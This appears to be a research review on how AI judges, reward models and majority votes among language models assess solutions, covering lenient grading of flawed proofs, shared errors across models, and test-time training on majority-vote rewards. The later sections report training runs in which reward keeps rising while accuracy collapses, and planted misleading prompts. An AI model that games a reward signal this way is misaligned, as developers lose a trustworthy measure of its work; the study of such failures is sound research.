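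A follow-up in the same paper shows why it is hard to call a preference for predictable text a mistake. The researchers tried to write pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability, then rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. A judge that marked down the less predictable stories would often have been right. The same may be true of proofs, since a strange step can be either a mistake or an original idea.

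### Flawed proofs that look right

Mathematical proofs are useful for these tests because experts can say which ones are correct. AI judges that grade proofs seem to err more often by being too generous to bad work. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared an AI grader that had a reference solution and a marking scheme with one that had neither. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points out of 7, the grader without these aids gave 1.7 points too many on average. Among the 20 proofs with the largest disagreements, 80% had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error.

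However, polish is a matter of style, and the errors in the polished work may have been peculiar to one proof. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, controlled the form of the proofs more closely. They took official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should reduce the grade by a known number of points, such as applying a lemma without justification. The resulting 48 solutions, some flawed and some complete, largely follow the official route. Two human experts' grades agreed at 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of the 20 AI models agreed with the expert grades that well.

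These flawed proofs have a familiar form, but Ospanov and colleagues chose the errors to fit the marking scheme, not because many people make them. The study therefore shows that AI judges miss some errors in conventional proofs. A judge could do better or worse on an error that appeared thousands of times in its training corpus.

Reward models that score each step have a similar weakness. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that they often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It traces this partly to their training data, where most labelled steps are correct because even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error.

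A reward model can be right on average about how often a kind of step is correct and still pass every wrong step of that kind. Suppose 90% of the steps in the training data are correct, and some kind of inference is three times as common among the wrong steps as among the correct ones. That inference is a clear warning sign, but it only lowers the odds that a step is correct from 9:1 to 3:1, so a well-fitted model still gives the step a 75% chance of being correct. An error doesn't have to be widespread to get through this way, as long as it resembles steps that are usually correct.

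Judges that reason before giving a verdict make a different mistake by excusing flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examined how reasoning models evaluate such solutions. The models frequently solved the problem themselves, confirmed that the answer matched, and then either missed the flaw or detected something odd and generated a justification for it. This leniency disappeared when the final answer was wrong.

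A judge that works this way would probably reject the subtraction argument for the bat and ball, since it would calculate 5 cents and the argument gives 10. It might well accept the argument that the ball costs half of the ten in $1.10, which also gives 5 cents. If the judge itself calculated 10 cents, it might accept the subtraction argument and look for faults in the algebra. Whether such a judge rejects a common error may therefore depend mostly on whether it makes the same error.

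### Judges that resemble the solver

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check one another's solutions. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. For example, if a solver is right on 60 problems out of 100, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, then 54 of the 66 accepted solutions (82%) are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of the wrong solutions, the gain is only 3 points.

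Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of unrelated models. The gain fell as the verifier's own solutions became more similar to the solver's. Better solvers accepted a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family than weaker solvers did, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

One would expect this if models fail to notice errors they would make themselves. But a better solver's remaining mistakes are also likely to be subtler, and so harder for any judge to catch. Some models also check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of the outputs from one family, Qwen3, so its wrong solutions had often already passed one check. A preference for familiar style could contribute as well. The experiment compared whole models, so it doesn't show how much of the effect each explanation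 accounts for.

### Valid proofs by another route

Much less research has examined the opposite mistake, marking down a correct proof because it is unusual. The most direct evidence comes from *When LLMs Help*, a study of a course at an American university. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The model had the instructor's solution, and the researchers observed that it sometimes compared a student's work directly with that solution and gave a lower grade when the approach differed significantly.

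Mahinpei and colleagues don't say how often this happened. When grading the quality of the solutions, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants chose the same grade 87% of the time, while the model agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63% of the time. On the last part of the question, the model agreed with each group only 33% of the time. They also found that the model judged errors more harshly than people did and objected to skipped steps that the course allowed, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from unusual approaches.

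Reference solutions seem to both help and harm grading. In the comparison of graders with and without aids, the aids lowered the scores of weak proofs and raised those of strong proofs by 0.8 points on average, so a reference is well worth having for proofs in general. But in the minority of cases where a valid proof takes a different route, the grader may treat the reference's route as the only valid one.

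A reference can also be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave AI markers deliberately false solutions to school and university physics questions. The marks moved further from those of human markers, which indicates that the models relied on the reference, but the answers were ranked about as accurately as before. Each question had only one answer to mark, so the ranking compared answers to different questions. Training depends on comparing answers to the same question, and the study doesn't show that a judge with a false reference would still put a correct answer above a wrong one in that case.

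Some developers instruct their judges not to mark down valid proofs for being unusual. The judge in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, must match the steps of a different but valid method to equivalent points in the marking scheme. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) has its judge use only the problem to decide what a complete solution must establish, so that the submitted approach doesn't influence the standard.

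Other grading rules favour proofs that use an expected method. The grading prompt in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives full marks to any complete and correct proof, but awards the single point for partial progress only if the guidelines mention that progress. An unfinished proof that uses an unlisted method can therefore get 0, while an equally advanced proof that uses a listed method gets 1. This difference could matter in reinforcement learning, because a policy that rarely finishes a proof learns mostly from partial credit.

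Human graders have such rules too. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) told its judges to fail a proof that cites an "unpopular" theorem if an online search doesn't immediately find it. The rule is sensible because language models sometimes invent theorems, but it also fails a correct proof that cites a real but obscure one. A reward model trained on these grades could learn to do the same.

Some evidence is also encouraging. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected 217 human strategies for 80 competition problems and asked four leading models to solve each problem in several ways. The models produced 50 valid strategies not on the human list. Two AI models did the first round of checking. People then reviewed 267 of the validity verdicts on which those two models agreed, and disagreed with one.

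Capable judges can therefore recognise at least some valid methods that the reference material lacks. However, Yang and colleagues don't report the judges' accuracy on those methods separately, and the competition problems they used had known final answers, which makes checking easier. Language models also wrote the solutions, so a strategy missing from a list of human solutions may still be one that language models often use.

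### Separating common from correct

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies both how common an argument is and whether it is correct while keeping the style the same. The nearest is probably *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), which tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and used Wikipedia data to measure each option's popularity. The models tended to choose popular options over less popular correct ones, especially on questions designed as traps. But they were answering questions, not scoring arguments. The popularity measure also reflects how well known the thing named by an option is, such as Sydney, rather than how many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

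The experiment would need four solutions to each problem. For the bat and ball, they could be these:

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Algebra, giving 5 cents | Two bars of different length, giving 5 cents |
| Wrong | Subtraction, giving 10 cents | Halving the total, giving 55 cents |

One writer would rewrite all four solutions in the same tone and at about the same length. Suppose a judge then gives the common correct solution 9 points, the rare correct one 7, the common wrong one 6 and the rare wrong one 2. Being common adds 2 points to a correct solution but 4 to a wrong one, so this judge rewards shared errors more than its general preference for familiar methods would explain. Training on its scores would still favour the rare correct solution over the common wrong one, by 7 to 6, but would favour the shared error if those two scores were reversed.

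Researchers would have to measure commonness by counting what people write or answer, because the likelihood a language model assigns to a text also depends on its wording. Much of the material already exists. Yang and colleagues have sorted correct solutions by strategy, and surveys of students record which wrong answers are common.

Matching the style would be harder, since an unusual method often needs unusual vocabulary. The bat-and-ball problem would be too easy, because a current judge would solve it and reject 10 cents. The experiment needs errors that the judge is likely to make, and beliefs that mathematicians gave up in 2026 might supply some. A judge trained only on text from before October 2026 could score a valid step from the new multiplication algorithm against a flawed argument for the limit that most experts had expected.

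## Does agreement among models show that they are right?

A judge that has learned a common mistake will probably miss it in someone else's work. Taking a majority vote among several models helps only if the other models haven't learned the same mistake. Two studies of this seem to disagree. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that voting among language models doesn't reliably make their answers more accurate. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that a panel of different models picks correct answers better than repeated samples from one model, and roughly matches or beats the best trained reward models.

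### Five ways of counting votes

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers. Of these, 100 were factual, 100 were about whether an everyday scenario makes sense, 100 were about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They prompted each model 25 times per question for a one-word answer without reasoning.

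The researchers compared five voting rules. The simplest takes the most common answer. A second takes the answer with the highest reported confidence, and a third weights each vote by its reported confidence. A fourth weights each vote by the model's prediction of how popular the answer will be. The fifth, the surprisingly popular rule of Prelec and colleagues, picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

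No rule for combining answers consistently beat the average single answer. On the factual questions, majority voting raised one model's score from 74.0% to 79.9% but left the largest model's at 69.9%. On the everyday scenarios, it sharply lowered three models' scores, in one case from 65.0% to 41.2%.

That drop is hard to explain. A majority vote can be so much less accurate than the model's individual answers only if most of the wrong majorities are narrow. Here, the model must have answered correctly at least 40% of the time on the questions where its majority was wrong. Narrow majorities should often change when the model answers again, but on these scenarios the most common answer changed in only 1.5% of cases when the researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers. The scoring may have contributed to the drop.

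On the questions about future events, every rule did about as well as guessing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat this as their clearest negative result, but it is weak evidence about whether the models share errors. Under Condorcet's theorem, voting doesn't improve accuracy when each voter is right half the time, even if the voters are fully independent.

Accuracy on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam was 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The test's makers had rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so this filter selects questions on which models agree on an error. The result confirms that such questions exist but not that they are common.

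### The surprisingly popular rule among models

The surprisingly popular rule pointed away from the truth on those 35 questions. Choosing the opposite of whatever it selected gave the right answer 80% of the time. On the other sets, choosing the opposite did about as well as guessing. (An appendix says that the rule brought large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but individual models scored only 8% to 29% there under the rule, which fits the main text.)

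The rule needs a minority that knows the right answer and expects the majority to be wrong. Repeated samples from one model are unlikely to include such a minority, because the "yes" and "no" answers all come from the same model and draw on the same information.

Another problem is that when predictions are close to the actual vote, small errors in them decide the outcome. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked the models what percentage of language models would say yes, and the models predicted this well. Suppose 95% of samples say yes and the average prediction is 85%. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular because it got more votes than predicted, so the rule returns the majority answer whether or not it is true. This may be why the rule's accuracy for individual models was usually within three percentage points of majority voting.

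Confidence didn't help either, since it rose with agreement about as much as with accuracy. Althoubi (2026) tested this more widely in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* and found that none of 280 combinations of model, question set and confidence-based rule beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin.

### A panel that beat repeated sampling

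Liu had Qwen3-235B, a large open model, write 12 solutions to each problem. Every selection method chose from those 12, so no method could win by producing better solutions. One method took Qwen's most common answer, and another asked Qwen to rate each solution from 0 to 10. For the panel method, three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the problem once without seeing Qwen's work. This method chose the solution whose answer matched the answers of the most panel members.

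On the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen's most common answer was right on 11 of the 30 problems (36.7%), and the panel's choice was right on 17 (56.7%). No method of choosing among Qwen's answers could have done better, because Qwen failed all 12 attempts at each of the other 13 problems. Choosing by Qwen's ratings of its own solutions did worst, with 9 right (30.0%).

The panel's lead was smaller on larger problem sets. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel scored 72.6%, compared with 65.4% for Qwen's most common answer. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the scores were 96.6% and 95.2%. On the GPQA science questions, they were 35.9% and 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

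Liu also had four trained reward models choose among the same solutions. The best of them equalled the panel on AIME 2024 and came within one percentage point of it on MATH. On GPQA, which is outside the mathematics most of them were built for, they scored between 26.8% and 32.3%. The panel scored higher than all four, but its lead over the best was small enough to be due to chance.

These scores depend on the models and prompts that Liu chose, and leading models at the end of 2026 do far better on such tests. Even within the study, using DeepSeek instead of Qwen to write the solutions raised the panel's AIME 2024 score to 83.3%.

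The panel may have won partly because some of its members were better at mathematics than Qwen. When the four models voted directly on AIME 2024, they got 70.0% right. Removing Claude or Kimi lowered their accuracy to 50%, and removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. To separate variety from strength, Liu compared votes among different models with votes among repeated samples of one model, averaging over the same four models so that both kinds of group were equally strong. Variety added between 12.5 and 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but its effect on AIME 2025 and GPQA was between −0.8 and 3.6 points. The evidence that variety itself helps much therefore comes mainly from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

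### How often a whole panel makes the same mistake

The worst case for any reward based on agreement is a question on which every model gives the same wrong answer. Liu calls the frequency of such questions the shared-error floor, because no method that looks only at agreement can detect these errors. The formula for it is

floor = s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/r − 1.

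M is the number of models and a is their average accuracy. The error correlation r is the degree to which two models are wrong on the same questions. The probability that a model that is wrong gives the one shared wrong answer is s. Another way to express r is k. When k is large, all questions are about equally hard, and when k is small, some are easy for every model and others are hard for every model.

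The product in the formula is the probability that all M models are wrong. Each factor is the chance that one more model is wrong, given that the previous ones are. For three models with a = 0.7, s = 0.8 and r near 0, every factor is about 0.3, so all three are wrong on about 0.3³ = 2.7% of questions. When all three are wrong, the chance that they all give the shared wrong answer is 0.8³ = 0.512, so they agree on that answer on about 1.4% of all questions.

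If r = 0.5, then k = 1. The first model is wrong with probability 0.3/1 = 0.30. If it is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 1.3/2 = 0.65, and if both are wrong, the third is wrong with probability 2.3/3 = 0.77. All three are therefore wrong on about 15% of questions, and multiplying by 0.512 gives a floor of 7.7%.

Adding a fourth model of the same kind would lower the floor to 0.3% when r is near 0, but only to 5.1% when r = 0.5. Spreading the models' errors across different wrong answers would lower the floor much more. With r still at 0.5 but s at 0.2, three models would agree on an error on only about 0.1% of questions, though all three would be wrong together just as often.

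The table shows what Liu measured when the panel of four answered directly. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU-Pro questions have ten options each.

| Test | Questions | All four agree | Wrong when all agree | Unanimous errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 93.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH | 500 | 85.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
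| Olympiad problems | 674 | 53.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 198 | 13.1% | 23.1% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 48.0% | 29.8% | 14.3% |

Liu concludes that blind spots are mostly specific to each model in mathematics and partly shared across models in science. The table supports this less clearly than Liu suggests, because the floor is higher for olympiad problems than for GPQA. AIME also had only 60 problems, so its zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

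For a developer who wants to reward unanimous answers, the share of those answers that are wrong is more useful than the floor. A unanimous panel was wrong one time in 200 on MATH, almost one time in four on GPQA, and three times in ten on MMLU-Pro. The floor for GPQA looks low only because the models seldom agreed.

Some of these errors come from the test rather than the models. Liu read all six of the unanimous errors on GPQA and found that two were correct answers in a form the grading program didn't recognise. In another, all four models gave a heat of formation as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key had the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The other three look more like shared misconceptions. For example, every model linked an absorption line to the hydrogen signal astronomers usually associate with it, but the key gave the source as cold atomic gas between the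 stars. Nobody reports a similar check of the 143 unanimous errors on MMLU-Pro.

The formula explains why the floor exists better than it predicts the floor's value. With a single shared wrong answer, it gives 41% for MMLU-Pro and 0.5% for the olympiad problems, against measured values of 14.3% and 4.0%. A refined version, which allows several popular wrong answers and replaces s^M with the sum of s₁^M, s₂^M and so on, gives 15.5% and 2.2%. Both versions require an answer key, because measuring a, r or s requires knowing which answers are wrong. For questions without a key, a developer has to estimate the floor on other questions and hope that the estimate still applies.

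### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

Two models can be wrong on the same questions because those questions are hard, but this harms a vote less than if they give the same wrong answer. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 among repeated samples of one model, 0.52 among Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 among models from different developers. Most of the drop came from using several models instead of one, and only a little from choosing them from different developers.

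Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite two 2025 studies on this question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues found that when different models miss the same question, they often give the same wrong answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable and as their training becomes more similar. If so, replacing a panel's weak members with strong ones will reduce the number of errors, but the members may all agree on a larger share of the wrong answers that remain.

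Althoubi found a similar trade-off within single models: reasoning made them wrong less often but more consistent when they were wrong. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, since each can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning first. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH, they matched 51% of the time instead of 38%. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average.

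Different models can agree even when there is no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter, and 1 is perfect agreement. Some pairs of models reached 0.35. If both models in such a pair picked the four letters equally often, they would agree about 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

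The models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways, because the scale corrects for a shared preference for the same letter. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to tendencies that models share apart from any knowledge. This is plausible, but tendencies that decide a meaningless choice may matter much less when a question gives a model something to reason about.

Their results on mathematics are more relevant. They took 200 samples per problem on 128 MATH problems. On 53% of the problems that several models missed, the models converged on the same wrong answer, although they could have written any number or expression. Some of those cases may be mistakes in the answer key, in which case capable models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Even so, letting models write any answer doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

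### Why the two papers disagree

The simplest explanation is the format of the questions, which can by itself remove most of the gain from voting. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and s equals 1. Suppose five models are each right on 70% of questions and have an error correlation of 0.5. Under Liu's model of how difficulty varies, the correct answer wins the vote on 71.9% of yes-or-no questions. If the questions were open and no two wrong answers ever coincided, it would win outright on 80.8%. If the errors on yes-or-no questions were independent, it would win on 83.7%.

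Measurements support this. In Althoubi's experiments, two wrong answers from the same model matched between 10% and 26% of the time on AIME problems and between 59% and 77% of the time on MMLU-Pro. The number of options explains only part of this difference. MMLU-Pro has nine wrong options per question, so two wrong answers would match only 11% of the time if errors were spread evenly. Writers of multiple-choice tests also try to include tempting wrong options, and every model is given the same ones, whereas on an open question each model generates its own wrong answer.

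The two studies also differed in whether the models reasoned. Liu asked for numbered steps before the answer, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for a single word. In the Qwen3 comparison, reasoning cut the share of problems that were mostly answered wrong by almost two thirds, so the one-word prompt may have produced many wrong majorities that step-by-step answers would have avoided. Neither study put the same questions to the same panel in both formats, so we can't tell how much of the conflict comes from the format and how much from the reasoning.

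The two papers' findings on open mathematics agree more than their titles suggest. In the data from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, a model's most common answer was correct on 74% to 96% of MATH problems, depending on the model. They say voting succeeds in mathematics because verifiers can filter out wrong answers, but a majority vote uses no verifier, and Liu's panel didn't use one either.

The choice of baseline also matters. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average may include questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. A vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help.

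However, the average model scored only 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Voting therefore helped only developers who didn't know which model was best, since the best model outscored the vote. Liu likewise acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. To find the strongest model, a developer needs an answer key for at least some questions of the same kind, like the one experts had written for Colombian law.

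Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer but voting can't recover it. The figure doesn't support that inference, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. Some of the hardest questions were poor tests of legal knowledge. Two depended on a document the models weren't given, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

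Agreement may still be useful for flagging questions that need extra checking, as a summary of the later version of the first paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests. Disagreement is easier to use, because models that give different answers can't all be right. Liu tested a scheme that asks two models first and consults two more only if they disagree. It matched the accuracy of the full panel on all five tests in that experiment, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on MATH and 3.4 on GPQA. It can't correct an error that the first two models share, because it stops when they agree.

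### Letting a minority's reasoning count

When most models share an error, no fair way of counting their answers can correct it. Jiayuan Liu, Shiyi Du and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Consensus Trap* for rules that treat all models and all answers alike. Suppose three of five models give the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 5 cents, and two answer 10 cents. A useful rule should usually choose 5 cents. Now suppose three answer 10 cents and two answer 5 cents. Only the labels have been swapped, so the rule must now usually choose 10 cents, which is wrong. A better method has to use something other than the answers, most obviously the reasoning behind them.

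In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe AgentAuditor, a method that compares arguments where they diverge. It splits each solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree. If seven solutions to the bat-and-ball problem subtract and three use algebra, the seven become one branch and the three another. A judge model reads the steps before the split and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better branch. The judge also sees how many solutions support each branch, but only as a hint. Yang and colleagues also train the judge on past cases in which the majority was wrong and a minority was right.

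The researchers tested AgentAuditor with small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, AgentAuditor chose the correct answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems. A majority vote scores zero on these cases by definition. An ordinary AI judge that read all the solutions scored about nine points lower than AgentAuditor on both sets, according to the paper's text.

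Overruling majorities can discard correct answers, because most majorities are right. When the majority was correct, AgentAuditor kept the correct answer 97.3% of the time on GSM8K and 91.7% on the competition problems. It therefore beats voting on GSM8K if there is at least one case with a correct minority for every 24 with a correct majority, and on the competition problems if there is at least one for every ten. Both sets met this condition, and AgentAuditor beat voting by about three to six points on each, depending on how the models worked together.

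The method also depends on detecting where solutions diverge. "So the ball costs 10 cents" and "so the ball costs 5 cents" differ only in the number, so a program that merges similar steps might put them in the same branch. Even if the program separates them, the judge can make the same mistake as the majority.

In *The Consensus Trap*, models in the minority can correct a solution before it is finished. Five models take turns extending one solution by up to 100 tokens, each continuing from what the others have written. If the text contains a mistake, a model can add a correction, which the next model then receives as part of its input. The researchers produce five solutions this way and take a vote among them.

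To test the method, the researchers added a sentence to some models' prompts confidently asserting that a particular wrong answer was correct. Taking turns beat an ordinary vote by an average of 0.1 percentage points when one or two of the five models received this sentence, and by 25.1 points when three or four did. On a task that involved tracking seven objects as people swapped them, with three models misled, an ordinary vote was right 0.8% of the time and taking turns was right 89.1% of the time.

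A smaller experiment suggests how two unaffected models can outweigh three misled ones. After each turn, the researchers used a copy of the model that hadn't seen the misleading sentence to measure how strongly the text so far favoured the correct answer over the planted one. In a full round, each turn by an unaffected model moved the log-odds toward the correct answer by 0.35 on average, while each turn by a misled model moved them away by only 0.05. The net change was therefore about 2 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.55 in favour of the correct answer. Misled models evidently had some difficulty arguing for a wrong answer once the text contained correct steps.

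The results also depend on when the models exchange their reasoning. In a more familiar arrangement, the models wrote complete solutions, read one another's, and then revised their own before voting. When most of the models were misled, this did only 4.0 points better than an ordinary vote. When a minority were misled, it did 5.2 points worse, perhaps because the models that were right also read the misled models' arguments.

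These results probably overstate how well the method would work on errors that models have learned in training. The misled models could usually solve the problem without the extra sentence, so a correction only had to bring back reasoning they could already do. If four of five models reach the same wrong answer by their own reasoning, the fifth has to get them to reject a step they would normally take. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false claims usually resisted such arguments.

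## Training runs that reward the majority answer

Voting alone doesn't change a model, but training a model on its own majority answer makes that answer more likely next time. Researchers have run this experiment many times since 2025, so there is direct evidence of what happens when agreement is the reward.

### How the method works

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without using the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question. A program extracts the final answers and rewards the solutions whose answer is the most common. The training algorithm then adjusts the model using 32 of the 64 solutions. The adjusted model writes new solutions in the next round, so the rewarded answer can change during training. For AIME 2024, training went through all 30 problems 80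 times.

Rewarding the majority answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where it did nearly as well as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the true answers. Its score on the GPQA science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B improved less on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

After training, the Qwen model's single answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority votes. A model that had only learned to repeat its old majority answers would have matched those votes, so what it learned on some questions must have helped on others. Part of the improvement may have come from shorter solutions. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2,339 tokens per solution before training and 624 after, with a limit of 3,072. Many of the original solutions probably reached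 the limit before giving an answer.

### What one step does to the probabilities

He and colleagues worked out how this reward changes a model's preferences on a single question. In their analysis, each step maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If the reward stays fixed during the step, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so they gain a factor of e^(1/β) before rescaling, and all others gain nothing. If the majority answer starts with total probability p, it ends with

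p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

Suppose a popular wrong answer has probability 0.45, the correct answer has 0.35, and other mistakes account for the remaining 0.20. With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72.

| Full steps | Popular wrong answer | Correct answer | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
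| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With an answer key, the first step would have raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.35 to 0.59. After four steps of majority reward, a batch of 32 new solutions has about a 64% chance of containing no correct one. Switching to an answer key at that point would often achieve nothing, because the batch would contain no correct solution to reward.

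He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 if the process continues. In the limit, the model writes only solutions that end in the original majority answer, with their relative proportions unchanged from the start. Each full step eventually multiplies the remaining gap, 1 − p, by about e^(−1/β). The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises p. The proof strengthens the second assumption by requiring each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of a full step, because otherwise p could keep rising by ever smaller amounts and never pass, say, 0.7.

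Real updates cover only part of a full step, so He and colleagues checked the prediction on four problems, using 1,024 solutions per round. On one problem, the most common answer's share of the solutions rose from 6.6% to 99.0% after 50 steps. On the other three, it rose from between 11% and 15% to above 98%. The majority answer stayed the same throughout.

When errors are scattered, a correct answer can win a single vote with 8% support, as long as each wrong answer has less. But if a wrong answer leads with 7%, training that rewards the majority answer can make it almost unanimous. A model's agreement with itself is therefore much weaker evidence once it has trained on its own votes.

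The assumption of a stable majority is less safe when each vote uses few solutions. With the starting probabilities in the table, the correct answer would win outright in about 30% of votes among 8 solutions and in roughly one in six votes among 64. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways a vote can go wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the sample may fail to show which answer is most probable. As with Condorcet's voters, a larger sample fixes only the second problem. Wang and colleagues add that a developer generally can't detect the first without outside supervision. When the most probable answer is wrong, larger samples do harm, because the correct answer is rewarded only if it wins a vote by chance, which happens less often as the sample grows.

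The theorem also defines the penalty relative to the current policy, which changes at every step. If the penalty were always relative to the original model, training toward a fixed majority answer would bring that answer's probability only to the value it reaches after one full step, which is 0.69 in the example. This protects the correct answer only if β is large. With β = 0.1, the same formula gives the wrong answer a probability above 0.9999.

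### Early gains and later collapse

To see what happens over a long run, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with the true answers. At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the true-answer run on three competition benchmarks. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of solutions, and tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

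*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, lists several other training runs that collapsed under majority voting. In one, the share of correct solutions fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

The convergence theorem doesn't fully explain these collapses. If the model settled on its original majority answer to every question, it would end up as accurate as those majority votes, which are usually more accurate than its single answers. To end up less accurate than it started, the model must learn something harmful that spreads across questions. Perhaps it learns ways of answering that produce agreement whatever the question is.

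In a smaller experiment by He and colleagues, this kind of training corrected little. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of majority agreement. The answer whose tokens the model gave the highest probability changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

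Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote rewards also gained more from training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the time to collapse to test which models are worth training, since measuring it requires no answer key. This fits their view that the reward works for as long as a model's confident answers tend to be correct.

### When wrong majorities do little harm

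The same researchers found that training on wrong answers can help. They chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the majority answer was correct on one or two problems in a few early steps, and on none after 100 steps. The model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which it had not trained on.

The small number of problems may matter more than whether their labels are right. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 randomly chosen problems never caused a collapse, while training on 512 or more consistently did. With 512 problems, the model also drifted about twice as far from its original behaviour as with 32. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it reasons in general. That would explain why majority-vote training is safer on a short test than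 on a large collection, but not why training on the short test improves results on other tests.

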